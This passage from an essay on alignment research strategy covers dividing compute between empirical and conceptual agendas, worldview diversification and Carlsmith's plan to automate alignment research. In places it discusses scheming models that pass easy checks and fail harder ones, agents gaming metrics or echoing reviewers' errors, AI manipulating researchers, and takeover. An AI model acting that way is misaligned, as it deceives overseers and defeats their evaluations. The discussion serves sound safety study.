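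Another commenter thought the argument resembled a suspicious pattern of opposing an obviously good thing because other people might react badly to it. They were more worried that work on legible problems often directly makes illegible ones worse, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as the central example. Wei Dai replied that the case against working on AI capabilities also depends on how other people react.

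Wei Dai's argument supports some empirical work as well as conceptual agendas. Many of the illegible problems he lists in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* are philosophical, and he worries that AI systems' philosophical competence is a neglected problem, a subject he also discusses in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*. But experiments are often the best way to make a problem legible. A company leader who would never read a paper on deceptive objectives might respond to a model organism that lies to its users. The argument therefore supports empirical work that reveals a new problem more than empirical work that reduces a familiar one, even if both use the same agents and cost the same.

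It also implies that an agenda's value can change quickly. Wei Dai thinks that once researchers have made a problem legible, they should consider moving to another, since working on the first one directly may then do more harm than good.

### What the weights mean

The weight *wᵢ* has so far been an agenda's importance, which could mean, among other things, the funder's confidence that the school is right. An agenda's share of compute shouldn't simply match that confidence, because it also depends on how well the agenda can use compute. If exactly one of the two agendas can work, and the chance of finishing the job depends on compute in the same way as before, a funder who is 80% confident in the empirical agenda should give it 67% of the compute, and one who is 50% confident should give it 43%. The empirical agenda gets less than its share of the confidence because it is more productive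 and can reach a good chance of success with less compute.

Another possibility is the value of the next result, which falls as results accumulate. The formula already accounts for this fall, so a funder should not also use this value as a weight, which would count the fall twice. It is simpler to compare the next results directly. If one unit of compute produces either five empirical results or one theoretical result, some compute should move to theory when the next theoretical result is worth more than the next five empirical ones. The funder can repeat this comparison after each move without knowing σ.

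*How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* applies this marginal reasoning to charity and argues for funding the best area until another dollar there would do less good than a dollar in the next best. This rule can produce very concentrated portfolios. For example, the paper guesses that work on wild-animal suffering could absorb about $1 quadrillion a year before becoming less effective at the margin than work on US policy. Someone with a different view of animals would get a very different answer from the same rule.

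Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has long faced this kind of disagreement. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why it puts significant resources behind several worldviews, which are sets of highly debatable beliefs that each favor a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favor global health, and another might favor preventing catastrophes.

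Part of his case is about diminishing returns. He guessed that in some causes, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does five units of good in the best one and one unit in each of the others. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview does 10 units, while dividing it equally does 14. If returns diminish at the same rate throughout, the optimal split gives the best worldview about 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, which does almost 16 units.

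Karnofsky limits the argument in ways that also apply to alignment. It fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, and he does not think a person giving $100, or even $100,000, a year should diversify. A small alignment funder can support one neglected agenda and leave the balance of the field to others.

He also offers an ethical argument. People with different values might agree, before they know which of them will be rich, that whoever ends up with most of the money should spend some of it on what the others care about. With the returns he assumes, the rich person loses at most half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and the others gain a great deal by theirs.

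Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, relies most on the idea that some moral views have no common scale. The organization generally divides money by how credible each worldview seems, accepts that this does not maximize impact by any single standard, and does not claim to have a precise formula.

These ethical arguments apply less well to alignment schools. An interpretability researcher and an agent-foundations researcher may both want an AI system that doesn't take over the world and disagree only about how to get it. Since one of them could turn out to be wrong, the funder has a reason to hedge, but it doesn't owe each of them a share in the way Karnofsky's rich person might.

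Some disagreements in alignment involve values. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals: systems that reliably do what people ask, systems that don't worsen harmful social trends, and systems that don't pursue goals leading to a takeover. Work on one can set back another. For instance, reducing a model's tendency to state falsehoods as facts makes it more reliable but also more competent, and people worried about a takeover may object to that.

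The allocation formula can't represent this kind of conflict, because progress in any agenda always increases *V*. If one school's success can damage another's, the funder needs to subtract the damage before comparing returns. For some agendas, the best amount of compute might be zero even if they are highly productive by their own standards.

### Dividing compute without knowing the numbers

To use any of these rules, a funder has to guess σ, the weights and each agenda's productivity. Bowkis and colleagues note that steering a body of research is itself hard to supervise, because someone has to judge which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research is broad enough. A larger committee would not necessarily make these judgments better. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep this job in the later stages of automation, when human researchers would be like a funding body evaluating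 the results of its grants.

Funders are likely to overestimate agents' productivity in empirical work, because benchmark gains are easy to see. But this error matters less than being wrong about σ. If a funder believes that agents are ten times as productive in empirical work when the true figure is five, the empirical share rises from 83% to 91% at σ = 2 and falls from 31% to 24% at σ = 0.5. With the correct productivity figure, mistaking one value of σ for the other moves the share by 52 percentage points.

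The table shows how much this could reduce progress. It gives the progress from three simple divisions as a percentage of the best possible, again with equal weights and a fivefold difference in productivity.

| σ | Best empirical share | Empirical agenda gets 17% | Empirical agenda gets 50% | Empirical agenda gets 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 17% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 87% | 87% | 34% |
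| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 83% | 56% | 87% | 100% |
| Very large | 100% | 33% | 60% | 87% |

For these two agendas, dividing compute equally always achieves at least 60% of the best possible result, and no other fixed division has as good a worst case. Equal division has the best worst case for any productivity gap, although the guaranteed percentage falls toward 50% as the gap grows. A funder can use it without knowing which agenda is more productive. This is a better defense of fixed shares than the claim that compute should match confidence. But it assumes that the two agendas deserve equal weight, so it doesn't justify giving every eccentric proposal as much compute as interpretability.

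Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reaches a similar conclusion about a larger decision. His model divides an AI company's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator has to choose fixed shares before learning which of 13 assumptions about safety research is true, and picks the shares that minimize the largest possible regret. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also improve capabilities, the resulting risk of catastrophe is within 0.28 percentage points of what the regulator could have achieved from the same menu of shares if it had known which assumption was true.

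In the other cases, where safety research also advances capabilities, not knowing this can lead to a loss of 5.9 points even with a fairly small safety budget. Gan's model treats safety research as a single activity, so it gives no estimates for individual agendas. But its results suggest that a funder should try to find out which agendas speed up capabilities before trying to measure precisely how productive each one is.

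A funder with a strong view can still favor one agenda while guaranteeing the others a minimum share. Reserving 20% of the compute for the less productive agenda sacrifices 16% of the possible progress if the agendas are perfect substitutes. If they are perfect complements, the same reserve achieves 24% of the possible progress, whereas giving that agenda nothing achieves none. The reserve therefore protects against zero progress for a fairly small loss, but 24% is still poor, and a funder who thinks the agendas are probably complements should reserve much more.

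Minimum shares have already been proposed for safety research as a whole. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require AI companies to use some percentage of their compute for safety research and another percentage for customers. The customer requirement may be important because a safety minimum alone can speed up the race. In the racing model described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, companies that had to spend 25% of their compute on safety put all the rest into capability research, compared with 50% of their compute without the requirement. Risk still fell, but the faster racing offset some of the reduction. A minimum for agent foundations could fail in a similar way if a company met it by relabeling other work, so agent foundations researchers should have some say in what counts.

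The minimum for an agenda should also be large enough to be useful, and that may depend little on compute. Karnofsky found a huge benefit in having one full-time person on each cause, with one to three others who know enough to give informed feedback, and rapidly diminishing returns after that. For a theoretical agenda that agents can't yet help much, a few people like that may be more useful than a lot of compute. They could also tell the funder when agents had become good enough to make use of more compute.

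## Whether to automate empirical work first and conceptual work later

A funder doesn't have to decide once and for all between exploiting the difference in returns and offsetting it. It could give most of its compute to empirical agendas now, while agents are much better at them, and move compute to conceptual agendas once agents can do useful work there. Carlsmith argues for something close to this. He doesn't defend a particular balance, and he thinks empirical and conceptual work support each other, but he sees automated empirical research as an especially powerful way to automate the rest. His argument has four premises:

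1. Developers can automate empirical alignment research first, because people can evaluate it fairly well.
2. Automated empirical researchers can greatly improve scalable oversight, the science of how training generalizes, and transparency (ways of finding out what a model is thinking and trying to do).
3. With these tools, people can get conceptual research from AI that they have good reason to trust.
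4. There is enough time to do all this before somebody loses control of a very powerful AI system.

### Automating the empirical work

Carlsmith is describing agents that match the best human experts at all empirical alignment research, including choosing and interpreting experiments. No agent has shown that ability. Agents have done very well on scored problems, but Chen and colleagues warn that these results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended questions, and expert reviewers rejected both of the resulting papers. Even with scored problems, somebody has to keep selecting harder tasks, because benchmarks become too easy as models improve.

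But those reviewers could see what was wrong with the papers, which supports the claim that people can evaluate this kind of work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, generally doubts that people could evaluate alignment research written by AI. Carlsmith points out that even Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, because people can see whether the results are good.

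The plan can also begin before agents are that good, since many oversight experiments can be scored. In a test of debate, for example, researchers can count how often an uninformed judge picks the true answer. Agents like Anthropic's could probably already search for better debate rules.

### Tools for judging AI research

People can evaluate research by examining the work itself or whoever produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts he could invent such a story. The same alibi would be weaker evidence from a much smarter suspect, who could invent one. Similarly, when reviewers can't follow an AI system's argument well enough to judge it, they have to rely more on what they know about the system.

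Scalable oversight helps people judge the work itself. Carlsmith suggests testing it on questions with known answers that the people supervising the AI don't know. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. For philosophy, researchers could write subtly bad arguments, find readers who miss the mistakes, and check whether AI help lets those readers catch them. For forecasting, they could ask a model about events after its training data ends.

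The science of generalization studies the system that produces the answers. Suppose people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that training on level 2 would also carry over to level 3. Transparency tools could add to this evidence. If researchers could tell from a model's internals that it was trying its hardest to be right, they would have a reason to take its answers seriously even if they couldn't check them.

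Agents could run many experiments like these, so the tools will probably improve, but it is unclear how far. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI debates about it. Testing on easier problems also fails if the model is scheming, because a schemer can behave well on levels 1 and 2 and badly on level 3. Carlsmith thinks early models capable of this research may not scheme, but the plan needs a way to check whether they do.

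### From work people can judge to work they can't

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay asked how a better understanding of models would help anyone decide whether an untestable idea is a good contribution to alignment. The commenter worried that a model trained on cases people can judge may learn what looks good to people instead of what is good. It would then do well on levels 1 and 2, but its ideas for level 3 would look fine and not work.

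Suppose the task is to decide whether arguments are sound. Human reviewers correctly judge 98% of easy arguments, 90% of moderately hard ones and 60% of very hard ones. One agent is always right, and another always agrees with the reviewers. If the reviewers grade both agents, the one that agrees with them gets a perfect score at every level, while the one that is always right is marked wrong on 2%, 10% and 40% of the arguments. Training on these grades would favor the agent that repeats the reviewers' mistakes.

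Developers could tell the two agents apart if they had a reliable answer key for the moderately hard arguments, because the first agent would score 100% and the second 90%. The string theory experiment has such a key, because specialists know the answers even though the supervisors don't. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, using tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for others, or research problems solved after the model's training cutoff.

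The objection is therefore much weaker where somebody knows the answer, but it remains serious for a question like what agency is, where even the experts may be wrong. Carlsmith agrees that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy, and suggests using narrower questions on which philosophers mostly agree, such as whether an objection is strong. An agent could answer all of those correctly and still share the philosophers' mistakes on the larger questions.

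Bowkis and colleagues argue that generalization and scalable oversight both have unsolved problems here. Their example for generalization is an agent that must design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers can't easily grade the experiment, so they might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope the skill transfers. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict a bad measurement. To know whether the training task is a good substitute, developers need either a theory of generalization that can predict the outcome or an oversight method that can evaluate the real task.

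Most oversight methods break a hard task into easier ones, but some of the easier tasks still require judgement, such as deciding how relevant a model organism is to the next model. People then have to combine the answers. This is fairly simple in debate, because the debaters reduce a claim to a deductive argument and the judge can check the step they disagree about. It is much harder in a safety assessment, where the results may share assumptions and existing methods have no good way to account for this.

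Neither problem looks impossible to solve, and agents could help with both. But the claim that better tools will make AI's conceptual work trustworthy is still mostly a hope, and it is the weakest of the four premises.

### How much conceptual progress the plan needs

Carlsmith's main reply is that the plan needs AI systems only about as good as the best human alignment researchers, and that evaluating their work should be much easier than evaluating a superintelligence's. He is "cautiously optimistic" that building them won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He thinks it will mainly require a lot more of the kind of empirical research that people already do.

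This may sound circular, since the goal is to build an AI that can do conceptual research. Carlsmith answers that developers wouldn't need to make much progress in physics to build an AI physicist. He also asks how much untestable theory went into rockets and nuclear reactors. Engineers needed to understand both very well, but they could check most of that understanding with mathematics and experiments.

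The comparison with physics is a good reason to think developers can build a capable AI theorist without first solving the theory, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to trust one. People could learn to trust an AI physicist because its predictions kept coming true, but they would need some other reason to trust an AI philosopher. Carlsmith accepts that the safety case for an automated alignment researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk. He is betting that people can do this part without much AI help, which seems plausible if the new system is only slightly more capable than ones they have already studied.

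Another commenter suspected an unintentional "shell game" about which alignment work happens before developers have such a system and which happens after. If people still have to make sure all the research adds up to a coherent plan, they may slow the research down. If the AI does this too, people have to trust it with much more, and may need more conceptual progress first. Carlsmith replied that people could review the research while it continued and stop it only when they noticed a problem. He also said his analysis would not change much if readers assumed the more demanding kind of system.

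In a later essay on what he calls human-like philosophy, Carlsmith applies the same ordering within conceptual work. Developers would first build systems that don't go rogue and can help with empirical research and much conceptual research, such as safety cases. These systems would then help people work out how to handle the most delicate philosophical questions, including ethical ones, where people never find out whether they were right, as they eventually do with forecasts.

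He worries that one such question, how to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, can't wait. Most advanced AI systems that people use for research will be in a position to manipulate them. If making that distinction in unfamiliar cases takes subtle philosophical judgement, developers need to do at least that part of the conceptual work before they can rely on AI for the rest.

### Whether there would be time

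Even if the tools work, conceptual research may start too late, because some of its steps must be done in order. Suppose very powerful AI is six years away, and the three-step agenda described earlier would take people 15 years. After five years, agents become trustworthy enough to take over the agenda and work ten times as fast as people, so they can do ten years' worth of steps in the remaining year. If people start now, they will have done the first five years' worth before the agents take over, and the agents will finish just in time. If nobody starts until the agents are ready, a third of the agenda will be unfinished when very powerful AI arrives.

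Whether conceptual work can wait depends heavily on how fast the agents are. At 20 times human speed, they could do all 15 years' worth in nine months, so nobody would need to start early. At ten times human speed, a year of human work would save the agents only about five weeks, but those weeks could matter a great deal. At five times human speed, the agents would miss the deadline whether or not people started early. If the agents are plentiful but no faster than people, a late start would get only one of the 15 years done.

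A funder also has to weigh the chance that the tools don't work. Suppose it cares only about conceptual progress and has 100 units of compute in each of two years. A unit of compute used directly on conceptual work produces one unit of progress. If the funder uses the first year's compute to build better tools and they work, each unit of compute produces five units of progress in the second year. Working directly in both years produces 200 units, whereas building tools first produces 500 if they work and 100 if they don't. Building tools first is better if they have more than a 25% chance of working.

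If there is also a 50% chance that the second year comes too late to matter, the tools need more than a 50% chance to justify waiting. Someone who gives each of the first three premises a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all three hold at 34%. A 34% chance would justify waiting in the first case but not in the second.

Carlsmith lists too little time among the most serious ways the plan could fail, along with too little data, compute and effort. He writes that doing a frantic amount of automated alignment research while AI is rapidly improving itself would be extremely dangerous. He therefore wants developers to slow down capabilities research even if the automation succeeds.

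Commenters gave further reasons to doubt that there will be time. One suggested that a million fast-thinking AI systems with the abilities of Stalin might be better at taking over than at alignment research. Carlsmith expects AI that could take over to be capable of good alignment research too, but he allows that AI in some range of ability might be capable only of the former.

The same commenter also questioned Carlsmith's hope that commercial pressure will help solve the evaluation problem. An owner could give an AI system $100,000 and reward it only if it turned this into $1 billion. The owner would wait a year before giving the reward so that lawyers and accountants could look for wrongdoing, but wouldn't need to be good at judging business plans. If much of the economy can use AI in this way, companies may not need the tools that alignment research needs, although they would still have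 reasons to develop them for science. Another commenter similarly argued that revenue eventually shows whether AI capabilities have improved, but nothing equivalent shows whether a system is aligned. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate.

These doubts are a stronger reason to keep people doing conceptual work now than to have agents do it now. Today's agents can't do much of the conceptual part of agent foundations, so giving them less compute for it now would sacrifice little progress. But if people stop, the agenda loses years of work that has to be done in sequence.

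### Where people should work

Comparative advantage, an idea from the economics of trade, is also a reason to keep people on conceptual work. Under this principle, each worker should do the task for which they give up the least of something else, even if another worker is better at everything. Suppose a human researcher and an automated one can each spend the week on experiments or on conceptual arguments. The human should work on the arguments if each one means giving up fewer experiments than it would for the automated researcher.

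| Researcher | Experiments in a full week | Sound arguments in a full week |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 1 |
| Automated | 40 | 4 |

The human gives up two experiments for each argument produced, and the automated researcher gives up ten. If both divide their time equally between the two tasks, they produce 21 experiments and 2.5 arguments a week. If the human instead works only on arguments, and the automated researcher spends 37.5% of its time on arguments and the rest on experiments, they produce 25 experiments and the same number of arguments.

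The case for moving the human is stronger if nobody can trust the agent's arguments. If only one of its four arguments were sound, the agent would give up 40 experiments for each sound argument, and people would also have to spend time identifying it.

The example assumes that the agent can run experiments alone. If it can only help a human experimenter, raising her output from 2 experiments a week to 40, she gives up 40 experiments for each argument. Cheap AI labor would then be a reason for her to stay with experiments, unless 40 more experiments were worth less than one argument. That could easily happen when many results depend on the same untested assumption. Today's agents are between these two cases, since even OpenAI's often need human help with longer tasks.

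People also have to check what the agents produce. If an agent runs 40 experiments a week and each takes an hour to check, checking fills a researcher's 40-hour week. With two agents, she has to either leave half the experiments unchecked or spend half as long on each and miss more mistakes. An AI reviewer that cut each check to 15 minutes would leave her 30 hours a week with one agent and 20 with two. She could spend those hours on conceptual research, so better oversight would help that research even before any agent could do it.

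Bowkis and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the load. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to contain what researchers had learned from it. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and developers could train the first agent to make those predictions more accurate. People would have much less to read and fewer overlapping results to combine. But if the original conclusions were wrong, new studies that let the second agent predict them perfectly would be wrong too.

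Much of this checking is itself conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the early stages of automation, people will judge whether results hold outside the experiments, whether agents have gamed a metric, and whether the tests cover enough situations.

The need to check results suggests that many people should work close to the experiments instead of moving to agent foundations, though it doesn't show that they should go back to running experiments. Comparative advantage also applies between people, and an engineer with no background in mathematical philosophy can probably do more good by designing tests than by trying to define agency.

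Researchers could also use the difference by postponing some engineering. In a reply to Vladimir_Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Nikola Jurkovic recommends delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort compared with other work. Suppose a tool would take a researcher a year to build now but only a month with next year's agents. If she waits, she finishes just a month later and has a year free for something agents can't do. Waiting is a bad idea if other people need the tool during that year, or if the agents improve more slowly than she expects.

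### Unfinished agendas as a starting point for later AI

Vladimir_Nesov's post, originally a comment on a short post by Demski, gives a different reason for people to work on theory now. If powerful AI is only a few years away, people probably won't finish an agenda like agent foundations. But AI systems may be able to continue it, and they will do so better if people have already clarified the questions. Without that work, people would have to depend more on the AI's judgement about what to study. The argument applies more to agent foundations and decision theory than to interpretability, which could be useful sooner.

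The natural latents proof is a small example of this working, since the models could start from a conjecture people had already stated and a year of failed attempts to prove it. But the same people were still available to guide the models and check the result. It would be harder for an AI system to take over an agenda from old papers alone. One reader of the argument added that defining the boundaries of a new research area is among the longest tasks in research, so people may still be needed for it after agents can do most shorter tasks.

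Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Vladimir_Nesov's post, thought short timelines still make long-term research perhaps ten times less useful. Such research takes time away from work on current models or policy. If agent foundations is on the wrong track, an unfinished agenda could also lead later AI systems to repeat its mistakes. He suspected theorists might like the argument because it lets them continue their existing work.

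The factor of ten is a guess, but the lost time is real, and the loss is greater for a researcher who could do either kind of work equally well than for a theorist who has no better alternative. The danger of passing on bad ideas seems smaller if people record their doubts and failed attempts along with their proposals, although an agent trained to please them might still agree too readily.

The later AI systems would also need permission and compute for conceptual work. Jurkovic pointed out that company leaders, or the agents they trust, have to choose an agenda before a workforce of agents will pursue it. He concluded that theorists should work on their credibility and on a widely accepted explanation of how their research would help. Wentworth disagreed because he expected at least one company to keep selling access to nearly the best models, which researchers elsewhere could use for whatever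 they liked. Others replied that companies have far more compute than outside researchers and may stop selling their best models when these become too dangerous or too valuable. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model shows that outsiders can be behind, though not that they will stay behind for long.

People who expect agents to take over theoretical work should choose which parts to do themselves with that in mind. Another commenter suggested that the most useful things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it can work at all, which means doing the hard part first. A theorist today could work out which results would show that a definition of agency was wrong, and leave routine proofs about it until agents can do them.
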